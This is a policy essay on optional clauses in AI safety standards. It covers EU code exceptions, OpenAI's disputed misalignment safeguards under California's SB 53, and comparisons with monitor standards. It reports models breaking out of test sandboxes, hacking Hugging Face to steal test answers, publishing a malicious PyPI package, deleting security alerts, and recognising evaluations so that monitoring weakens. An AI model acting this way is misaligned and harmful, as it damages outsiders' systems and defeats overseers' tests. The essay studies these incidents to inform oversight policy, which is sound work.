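The shortage of evaluators is a better argument for the failed-search exception. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for leading AI developers, reported that few organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments. The forum isn't neutral, because its members' models would be assessed, but the AI Office's experience also suggests a shortage. The office selected 20 organisations for a workshop on evaluators' qualifications in July 2026, and experts from 19 took part, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. An organisation that is good at testing for cyberattacks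 may know nothing about biological weapons, so the number available for any one risk is probably smaller. Without an exception, a developer could be unable to release a model because every suitable evaluator was busy.

The AI Office is working on a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The scores would make it easier to check a developer's claim that it could find no suitable evaluator. A strict standard for independence could also make that claim true more often, because fewer evaluators would qualify.

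Cost is also a good argument for the similar-model exception, provided that the models are compared honestly. The drafters wanted scrutiny to be proportionate to risk, and money spent on re-testing a weak model can't then be spent on testing a strong one.

The main objection to both exceptions is that the developer initially decides whether it qualifies, and it can launch earlier if it decides that it does. HHS allowed US hospitals to make a similar judgement and came to regret it. The AI Office can overrule a signatory, but it will usually be examining a model that is already on sale. Requiring approval before a developer used an exception would fix this, but it would cause delays and give the regulator much more work. A simpler remedy would be to publish, for every model, whether outsiders evaluated it and, if not, which exception the developer used. I can't think of any commercial secrets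 this would reveal.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026. It can request information, demand access to models and have them recalled, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly sales.

The first test involves OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both signed the whole code. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission was already talking to both companies when its powers took effect, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026).

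Both handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, the monitoring of how people use the models, and external evaluation, which signatories may sometimes skip.

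In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of that report, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation or a fine.

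The companies still face scrutiny from the regulator despite signing the code, as one would expect if adherence is only evidence of compliance. Signing may even give the regulator more to ask about, because signatories promise to manage risks over a model's whole life, including its development, and to report serious cyberattacks within days. The Commission has not said whether it thinks either company broke these promises. Breaking them would not be an offence in itself, since the fines are for breaches of the Act, but a developer that had not followed the code could hardly rely on it as evidence.

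It is also uncertain whether the Act applies to these incidents, because it exempts research. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers both, since they happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption covers work done before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The agents reached real organisations' systems from tests that were supposed to stay contained, a case the Act's drafters don't seem to have had in mind.

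## OpenAI's safety framework and California's SB 53: a dispute over when safeguards are required

Developers that sign the EU code accept conditions that independent experts wrote, whereas California's SB 53 requires each developer to follow a safety framework it writes itself. In February 2026, weeks after the law took effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of skipping a safeguard that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguard applied only to models that can work independently for long periods, and that its new model could not do so.

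### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) places the heaviest duties on a developer that uses more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The duties concern "catastrophic risk", the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control.

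California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires such a developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks of models it uses internally. The developer chooses the thresholds and safeguards, and can change the framework as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

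A large developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about its compliance with its own safety framework. Lawmakers exempted statements that are reasonable and made in good faith, but the exemption covers only statements. A developer that misread that framework in good faith and left out a safeguard would still have broken the law.

Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is. That maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company these duties cover. Amendments had cut it from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. In an earlier version of the bill, the California State Assembly had included audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, but the final law doesn't require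 audits.

### The safeguard in dispute

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For all three, OpenAI defines a "High" and a "Critical" level and lists the safeguards that apply at each level. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

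On 5 February 2026, OpenAI published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, a safety report on a new coding model. This was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI added safeguards against misuse by customers, such as automated monitoring and identity checks for some users. But OpenAI's safety framework also lists safeguards against misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. A misaligned model that was good at hacking might disable OpenAI's monitoring or sabotage its research.

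The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards, as reported by Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. OpenAI argued that it didn't need them, because the model lacked "long-range autonomy". The disagreement comes down to a few lines:

| Where the text appears | Wording |
|---|---|
| Framework, safeguards for High cybersecurity | OpenAI must have safeguards "against misalignment" that meet its High standard "for large-scale internal deployment" |
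| Framework, risks of High cybersecurity | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that can bypass OpenAI's controls could undermine its handling of all other risks |
| System card | The safeguards "are needed when High cyber capability occurs 'in conjunction with' long-range autonomy" |

In the system card, OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions.

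### Which reading fits the text better?

The Midas Project bases its reading on the column that lists what OpenAI has to do. That column requires safeguards against misuse for external deployment and safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment, but it contains no condition about autonomy. The drafters evidently knew how to limit a safeguard to certain cases, and they didn't limit the misalignment safeguards to autonomous models.

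OpenAI's reading relies on the neighbouring column. Under the framework, safeguards are "risk-specific", and staff are to choose them by first working out how the harm could happen. The only misalignment risk listed for High cybersecurity involves long-range autonomy. If a model can't work alone long enough to cause that harm, a safeguard against the harm seems to have little purpose.

This is a reasonable explanation of why the safeguard exists, but two other passages suggest that it isn't limited to autonomous models. In a separate table, OpenAI's response to long-range autonomy is to require a report on misalignment safeguards if the model is also High or Critical in any tracked category. On OpenAI's reading, that entry already covers an autonomous model with High cybersecurity skills, so the line in the cybersecurity row adds very little. (OpenAI could answer that the table lists only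 "potential" responses, and that the cybersecurity row makes this one compulsory.)

The second passage is in an appendix on how OpenAI can show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are good enough. One of the five claims it may rely on is "lack of autonomous capability", supported by tests. OpenAI could therefore have made its argument within the framework, by writing a safeguards report with lack of autonomy as its main claim. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, would then have judged the evidence. Under OpenAI's reading, the framework does not require that report.

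*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, had given much the same interpretation as the Midas Project, identifying cybersecurity as the only category that triggers these safeguards. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote in February that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". He accused OpenAI of claiming ambiguity instead of admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release.

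The Midas Project's reading of the framework is better than OpenAI's. OpenAI's reading would be a defensible policy, but the company could have adopted that policy by editing one line of the framework before releasing the model.

### Did GPT-5.3-Codex have long-range autonomy?

Even on OpenAI's reading of the framework, the company had to know whether the model had long-range autonomy. The framework defines this as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long series of actions sufficient for something like a major cyberattack. The model must also be able to deceive people if the attack requires it.

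OpenAI told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate" this ability, according to its own experts and to proxy tests, which measure something related to the ability. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust evaluations or thresholds for long-range autonomy itself.

The best evidence for OpenAI came from *Model Evaluation* by Irregular, an outside security lab. The model completed none of the multi-stage attack scenarios. It often found a plausible way in, but failed to follow a consistent plan over several stages or to adapt when an early assumption proved wrong.

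OpenAI's own tests were less reassuring. The model succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, up from 8 for its predecessor, and OpenAI described the results as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". In one simulation, the model set off security alerts, found a key in a log file, used it to delete the alerts and then finished the task. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing centre, reported that the model was still making progress on hard cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours.

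These results make it hard to be confident that the model lacked long-range autonomy. They don't settle the question, because a model passed a simulation if it succeeded once in 16 attempts, and the simulated networks had fewer defences than a well-protected company's.

OpenAI also treated uncertainty about the two abilities in opposite ways. It classed the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule this out, but treated long-range autonomy as absent because it did "not yet have evidence" of it. If OpenAI had applied its cybersecurity rule to autonomy too, the model would have needed the disputed safeguards unless it could rule that ability out.

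OpenAI did monitor its staff's use of the model for signs of misalignment, and thought the results suggested a low risk. But it monitored this use after the fact, and conceded that such monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. Apollo Research tested the model and found little deception but strong sabotage skills. It noted that such gains in capability may reduce confidence in safety arguments based mainly on what a model can't do. OpenAI's argument about autonomy was of this kind.

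### Could California penalise OpenAI?

An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the company was "confident in our compliance" with frontier AI laws, including SB 53. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

That statement of confidence would be hard to challenge in court. Even if it was wrong, OpenAI could invoke the good-faith exemption by pointing to the ambiguity it had disclosed and to its experts' judgement. A challenge over the missing safeguard would be stronger because the exemption doesn't cover it, so OpenAI would have to persuade the court that its reading was correct.

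The attorney general would first have to establish that the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's legally binding framework in February. Nolan's article treated it that way, but OpenAI wrote it before the law existed. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it identifies as its framework under California's law. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

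The new framework would be harder to violate because its commitments are less specific. The Midas Project based its February complaint on one sentence, which the new framework leaves out. OpenAI now promises "appropriate safety mitigations" and uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. It describes most of its thresholds for loss of control as exploratory. OpenAI does commit to withholding a model if the remaining risk is above acceptable levels, but it also decides what is acceptable.

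### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model in a closed environment. The models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* that they worked on their own for days.

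In a letter, several states' attorneys general criticised OpenAI for not making sure the testing environment really was "secure and isolated" (Iowa Attorney General, 2026).

The intrusion weakened OpenAI's defence from February. The company already treated GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity, and a model that can spend days hacking a company without human direction also seems to have long-range autonomy. On OpenAI's own reading, a model with both capabilities requires the misalignment safeguards if the company uses it internally on a large scale. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, asked where those safeguards were.

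That same month, OpenAI described problems with another internal model, designed to work autonomously for very long periods. During limited use, staff saw unwanted behaviour that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access under monitoring. This was a responsible response, but the episode also shows that tests designed for shorter tasks can miss behaviour that appears only in longer ones.

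#### Was this "Critical"?

Calvin and Johnston also thought that the models had probably reached the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity. A model can qualify in either of two ways:

- It finds and develops working exploits for unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", without human help.
- It devises and carries out a novel attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

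One intrusion is weak evidence for the first, which requires success against many systems. As Johnston acknowledged, it was also unclear whether the flaws the models used covered every level of severity.

The second fits much better. The framework gives attacks that use previously unknown flaws as an example of novel operations, so the July attack probably counts as novel. The models' goal was to do well in a test, and nobody told them to attack Hugging Face. One could still dispute whether Hugging Face was defended well enough to count as "hardened", a term the framework doesn't define.

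Whether the models had reached the Critical level matters because OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether they had reached it, but said it was conducting a review with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

In August, OpenAI announced that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger controls. It also put its largest planned training run using reinforcement learning on hold. Smaller training work, research and customer products continued.

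The framework doesn't specify whether "halt further development" means that OpenAI has to stop all work on the model or only the work that makes it more dangerous. OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but this didn't commit it to doing so. It was still preparing the next version when it announced the training pause in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

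### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, although the incident did not trigger SB 53's disclosure rules, according to a Politico report summarised in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

The law's definition of a "critical safety incident" helps explain why. Loss of control of a model, or theft of its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but stealing test answers falls far short of the thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The closest category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk, but it excludes behaviour that a test was designed to elicit. Lawmakers narrowed some of these categories late in the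 process to cover only incidents that cause actual harm.

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation. Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The Hugging Face intrusion closely matches that description. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

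OpenAI opposed the state's first attempt at such a law in 2024 and supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it. Calvin found OpenAI's new account of that history "a little funny" but welcomed the request, because many policymakers still don't realise that a model can be dangerous before its release. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned that the extra costs could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals, but he also thought the rules might be necessary. He may well be right on both points. The existing law exempts developers with revenue of $500 million or less from its heaviest duties, and California could exempt them from the new duties too.

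The request came in the last days of the state's legislative session, which left little time to pass legislation. Granting it also would not have resolved the February dispute over what OpenAI's framework required and who should decide.

### Lowering safeguards when a competitor does

The Preparedness Framework contains another condition that OpenAI judges for itself. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards for that type of capability. It must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done, and it may make the change only if it:

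- judges that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim

The argument for this provision is that strict safeguards achieve less once criminals can get the same help elsewhere. If a rival's chatbot already explains how to make a weapon, OpenAI's refusal barely slows an attacker but still inconveniences honest researchers.

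But several developers could each use this argument. Suppose a careless rival's model creates a 10% chance of a disaster each year, and four other companies then relax their safeguards, each adding one percentage point. Each could call its own contribution small, but together they would raise the risk to 14%. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is also a weak limit if the rival has almost no safeguards.

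The argument works better for misuse than for misalignment. A criminal can switch from one company's model to another's, so the models are partly substitutes. But a rival's carelessness does not make OpenAI's own models less likely to escape from a test. The provision still allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards against both risks. The public acknowledgement is the provision's most useful part, because outsiders would at least know that OpenAI had lowered its standard.

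SB 53 does not require Anthropic, Google DeepMind or any other developer to use the same conditions as OpenAI. OpenAI notes that its safeguards reports parallel a practice in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, but two companies with similar reports can still disagree about when they need one. If all three said they complied with their frameworks, a customer would have to read three documents to learn what each had promised, including what it would do if a rival was less careful.

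### When the developer judges the condition

Checking whether an AI model has long-range autonomy is much harder for an outsider than checking whether a phone makes calls. OpenAI wrote the autonomy condition, interpreted it, chose the proxy tests and decided what the results meant.

OpenAI's internal checks also have limits. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints its members, makes the final decision, and can act without the group. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. Outside evaluators take part if OpenAI thinks a model warrants it and they are available.

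OpenAI also has an incentive to conclude that a condition is not met. After the July intrusion, it said that stronger controls on training and testing had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Even honest staff may accept a convenient test result more readily than one that would delay a launch.

Suppose a developer builds ten models that all have long-range autonomy, but its proxy tests detect that autonomy in only six. The developer adds the safeguards to those six and sincerely reports that all ten comply with its framework. An outsider can't tell which four lack the safeguards. For those four models, the requirement has had no more effect than an optional clause the developer skipped.

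OpenAI's choice still carried some risk. Unlike a US clinic that decides against encryption, OpenAI published its reasoning, including the weaknesses of its autonomy tests and its monitoring. This allowed the Midas Project to challenge the decision within days and gave the attorney general a public record to examine.

A better rule would require the safeguards for every model that is High in cybersecurity unless the developer can show that the model lacks long-range autonomy. OpenAI already accepts the burden of ruling out High cybersecurity skills. Developers would sometimes have to apply safeguards that a model didn't need, but they would also have a strong reason to develop a proper test for autonomy. The audits that California dropped from SB 53 would have helped as well. Even without such a test, an auditor in February could have reported that OpenAI was relying on a condition it couldn't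 reliably measure.

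## Where the display case fits AI safety standards and where it does not

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of leaving out a safeguard that outsiders couldn't see and that depended on a condition nobody could measure well. The Dell customer needed only one more line in a monitor's specifications. The other cases fall between these two, and they differ in who could notice the omission, who was harmed by it, and how much was at stake.

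| Case | What could be missing | Who could detect that | Who could be harmed | Could it be undone? | Was there a good test? | What the claim disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisplayPort Adaptive-Sync | Variable refresh rate | The computer, and the buyer after purchase | The buyer | Yes, by returning the monitor | For presence, yes; for quality, no open one until 2022 | Nothing about the feature |
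| HDMI 2.1 | Every new feature | Anyone who read a complete feature list | The buyer | Usually, by returning the product | Yes, for whether a feature was present | The features, if the seller listed them |
| EN 18031 | A password | The owner, during set-up | The owner, and strangers attacked through the device | Not once footage leaks | Yes: try to skip the password | Nothing about the choice |
| US health data rules | Encryption and other addressable measures | The clinic, and investigators who asked | Patients | Not once records leak | Yes, for a particular device | Nothing; the reasons stayed on file |
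| Boeing 737 MAX | A working alert, by mistake | Boeing | Passengers and crew | No | Yes; Boeing's tests found the fault | The manual wrongly described a working alert |
| ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 | Some controls, such as human approval of payments | The auditor, and customers who asked for the documents | Customers and the people their agents deal with | A wrong refund, often; a data leak, no | In part | The certificate alone did not list the omissions |
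| EU code of practice | Outside evaluation before release | The developer and the AI Office | Potentially anyone | Not always | In part | Which chapters a company signed, not which models outsiders evaluated |
| OpenAI's framework | Safeguards against misalignment | OpenAI, and others because it published its reasoning | Potentially anyone | Not always | No, only proxy tests for autonomy | A general claim, with the disputed reading in the system card |

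In the two display cases, the person who relies on the claim also bears the loss if a feature is missing, and can usually get a refund. In the other six cases, at least some of the harm can fall on people who had no say in the choice.

### What carries over from monitors

In six of the eight cases, a true claim could still leave a reader with a false belief about what was included. The exceptions are Boeing, whose aircraft did not match their certified design, and OpenAI, whose claim is true only if its reading of its framework is right. Whether the product is a monitor or a chatbot, the maker means that nothing compulsory is missing, while the customer assumes that it has whatever the standard is best known for. Someone who hears that a developer has signed the EU code may well assume that outsiders tested its latest model.

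A buyer also can't judge how well a feature works just from knowing that it is present. All 503 monitors that NVIDIA tested had Adaptive-Sync, and 28 passed its tests. Suppose an AI standard required developers to "evaluate the model for hacking skills". A developer that hired a specialist laboratory for a month and one that spent an afternoon on a public quiz could both truthfully claim to have met this clause.

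Optional clauses can also help a new practice spread. Makers added Adaptive-Sync to hundreds of monitors without any obligation, and outside review of AI companies has developed quickly in a similar way. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, assesses Anthropic's account of the dangers from its own models. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto their review but let them publish it without redactions.

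The terms were better for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out 16 days later and dealt with AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic gave the reviewers extensive non-public data. It could still redact confidential information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material mattered. A law passed a year earlier to fix the terms of outside review might have required only the weaker ones. But this is one company's arrangement with one evaluator, and others have had little time to adopt it.

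### An omission that gives no sign

A computer can detect whether a monitor supports Adaptive-Sync as soon as the two are connected, but an AI model has no equivalent signal for a missing evaluation. It answers questions just as fluently whether or not anyone has tested how it behaves when given internet access and a difficult task. The first sign of trouble may be an accident that affects someone who has never used the model.

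In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model had to find a hidden piece of data on a simulated network. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. The model looked for ways to pay for a phone number so that it could get an account on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed, and eventually found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. It then published a malicious package, which 15 systems installed. One of those systems leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database.

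The owners of those systems had not chosen an Anthropic model or relied on any claim about its safety. They also depended on Anthropic to find out what had happened, because an outsider could not have done so without its records. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in July. It discovered the fourth in August, although that one dated from January. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

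Anthropic had tested its models before release, but its audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never run a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted area. Nobody could have listed this test as an omitted option because nobody had thought of it, whereas the makers of the cheapest monitors knew that variable refresh rate existed.

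The incidents are better evidence about who can be harmed than about how large the harm might be. The models kept to their assigned task, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they did. The models were running without the safeguards that protect Anthropic's public products. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use and believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated.

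### Two omissions with the same expected loss

It matters who bears the harm, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a million people buy a monitor because they expect variable refresh rate, and 70% of them don't get it. If each of those buyers loses $40 through the trouble of returning the monitor or the lower value of keeping it, together they lose 1,000,000 × 0.7 × $40 = $28 million.

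Now suppose an AI developer skips an evaluation, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its model has a flaw that will cause $28 billion of damage. The expected loss is again $28 million.

| | Monitor (invented figures) | AI model (invented figures) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm | 70% for each buyer | 1 in 1,000 for the release |
| Loss if it happens | $40 for each buyer | $28 billion |
| Expected loss | $28 million | $28 million |
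| Who pays | The buyers | Mostly people outside the company |
| What the firm usually observes | 700,000 disappointed customers | Nothing |

The monitor's maker will soon hear from disappointed customers through complaints and reviews, but the AI developer will probably get no such feedback. If it skipped the evaluation for ten models, each with a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, it would still have about a 99% chance of seeing none (0.999^10 ≈ 0.99). Its staff could reasonably point to ten uneventful releases, but this record would be very weak evidence that the evaluation was unnecessary.

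The developer's incentives are also worse. Suppose the evaluation costs $5 million and has a 50% chance of catching the flaw, which the developer would then repair. This would cut the expected loss by $14 million, nearly three times the evaluation's cost. But if the developer expects to pay for only 10% of any damage, through lawsuits and lost business, the evaluation saves it just $1.4 million. The developer would have a financial reason to buy the evaluation only if it expected to bear at least 36% of the damage (5 ÷ 14).

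If variable refresh rate costs a monitor maker $5 to add, and buyers who see it on the box will pay up to $40 more, the maker can profit by including it. Disclosing whether a monitor has the feature can therefore fix much of the problem with monitors. Disclosure does less for an AI model, because the customers who read the claim would bear only a small part of any damage the model caused.

The result depends heavily on the chance of disaster. At 1 in 100,000, the evaluation would cut the expected loss by only $140,000 and would not be worth $5 million. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that chance for real models, and evaluations are one of the main ways to get a better one.

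### Why requiring an evaluation may not be enough

When developers have too little reason to run an evaluation, making it mandatory works only if the evaluation can detect the danger.

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. She worries that people who talk about auditing AI companies are "putting the cart before the horse".

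In METR's October review, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from its misaligned models was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. A developer could therefore carry out a long and serious assessment, reach a conclusion that outsiders share, and still lack a method that would work on the next, more capable model.

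Another problem is that a model may recognise a test. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

This doesn't mean the model behaved differently in those cases. But suppose, as a worst case, that a model misbehaves in 1% of situations when it suspects nothing, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, an evaluator who runs 1,000 cases gets only 40 informative ones. The chance of seeing no misbehaviour in them is 0.99^40, or about 67%. If the model had never suspected a test, the chance of seeing none in all 1,000 cases would have been less than 1 in 20,000.

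Suspicion can also distort results in the other direction. When Anthropic recreated the PyPI incident in a simulation, two newer models took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5 had, and only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They might have been more careful with a real target, or they might have been making excuses. Mythos 5 had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation when they were real. When researchers edited the evidence to make it clearer that they were real, it stopped only once the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, as one limitation of its assessment, the possibility that Anthropic's models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

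Evaluators can look for other evidence, such as the reasoning a model writes as it works, but this is getting harder too. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, that many of the properties that make monitoring models possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. In the PyPI incident, the model's written reasoning would have misled one of Anthropic's new monitoring systems into treating the environment as simulated.

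VESA dealt with a much simpler version of this problem by requiring laboratories to test monitors at their factory settings. Monitors don't detect tests and change their behaviour in response, so one rule was enough. AI evaluators have no rule that would prevent a model from distinguishing a test from ordinary use.

AI tests can also cause damage themselves. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses 43 runs in which AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of them, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its most dangerous cybersecurity tests while it tightened controls on internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designed the tests. It resumed most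 of its testing around the start of October. A law that required more hacking tests without requiring secure places to run them could have increased the risk to outsiders.

The invented example shows how a weak test could make matters worse. If the mandatory evaluation caught the flaw only one time in ten, it would cut the expected loss by $2.8 million, which is less than the evaluation cost. Suppose also that the original $28 million allowed for a monitoring system that stops one disaster in five, and that the developer switches this system off because the model passed. The expected loss would then be $31.5 million, compared with $25.2 million if monitoring had stayed on and $28 million if nobody had run the test.

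Evaluations are still worth running. They can find capabilities and bad behaviour that a model doesn't conceal, and Anthropic has added tests based on its own incidents. But a standard that requires an evaluation should also require the developer to report how likely the test was to catch the problem, and should not let the developer remove other safeguards merely because the model passed.

### Should AI safety clauses be optional at all?

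The weakness of current tests is also an argument for flexibility, since a mandatory clause could commit every developer to a poor method. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, a law review article, Mueller and Yoo (2025) defend voluntary AI standards as a "second-best" solution. Their ideal regulator would be expert, quick, democratically accountable and cheap to run. No such regulator exists, so they think imperfect standards should be compared with imperfect governments.

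They argue that a flawed government mandate does particular damage because everyone has to follow it until the government changes it. Their examples include the Clipper Chip, a US scheme to give law enforcement access to encrypted communications, which failed after a researcher published serious weaknesses in it. Voluntary standards have to compete for users. Many people once expected Bluetooth to become the usual way to connect devices to local networks, but Wi-Fi won because it was faster and had a longer range.

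Mueller and Yoo also consider letting governments set the required result and firms decide how to achieve it. This works for air pollution, where a regulator can limit emissions, but they think AI's risks are too varied for simple numerical targets. Under this approach, small firms would face penalties without knowing what to do, whereas a detailed standard at least gives them a list of steps.

Much of this argument for voluntary standards also applies to optional clauses within a standard. An optional clause on embedded evaluators, for instance, would let a few developers try the idea before a committee decided whether everyone should use it, so the other developers would lose nothing if it worked badly.

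The Wi-Fi example also shows the limits of this argument. People could tell that Wi-Fi was faster, so their choices rewarded the better technology. Customers can't tell in the same way which of two AI developers tests more thoroughly for dangerous behaviour, and most of the people a failure might harm aren't customers, so competition is likely to reward the cheaper or faster evaluation.

Mueller and Yoo accept that firms have little commercial reason to adopt some standards, such as those against algorithmic bias. They also discuss the fear that companies will adopt weak standards for show or move to committees that write lenient ones. They reply that several pressures push the other way:

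- Governments may impose stricter rules if voluntary efforts fail.
- Victims can sue for negligence or over a defective product.
- The public may turn against a company that prefers a weak standard to a better one.
- Regulators can punish firms that claim to follow a standard and don't.

These pressures are real, but an optional clause weakens some of them. The public can criticise a company for choosing the weaker of two standards only if the difference is visible, and two companies that follow the same standard can make the same claim even if one leaves out an optional safeguard. Punishing false claims doesn't help much when the claim is true. A lawsuit comes after the harm and may recover only part of it, so the developer is in the same position as the one in the invented example.

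The threat of regulation is probably the strongest of the four, at least while politicians are paying attention. But FAS, a US science policy organisation, points out that companies face no legal penalty for departing from the federal government's voluntary framework for AI risk assessment. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company has implemented it at all.

The better argument for making a measure optional is that nobody yet knows the right method. That argument is weak when the method is settled, as with encrypting a laptop, and weaker still if leaving out the measure endangers outsiders.

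### What companies did with earlier promises

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on AI safety, security and public trust. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence that each company had done what it promised. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%.

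The lowest average for any commitment was 17%, for protecting model weights from theft. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on it.

These figures measure public evidence, so a low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no adequate document from the company, but only one of the eight commitments was about publishing information. Companies also have good reason not to describe their defences against theft in detail. Apple signed in July 2024, only five months before the cut-off for evidence. Some other signatories mostly didn't develop models, so a commitment to protect weights made little sense for them.

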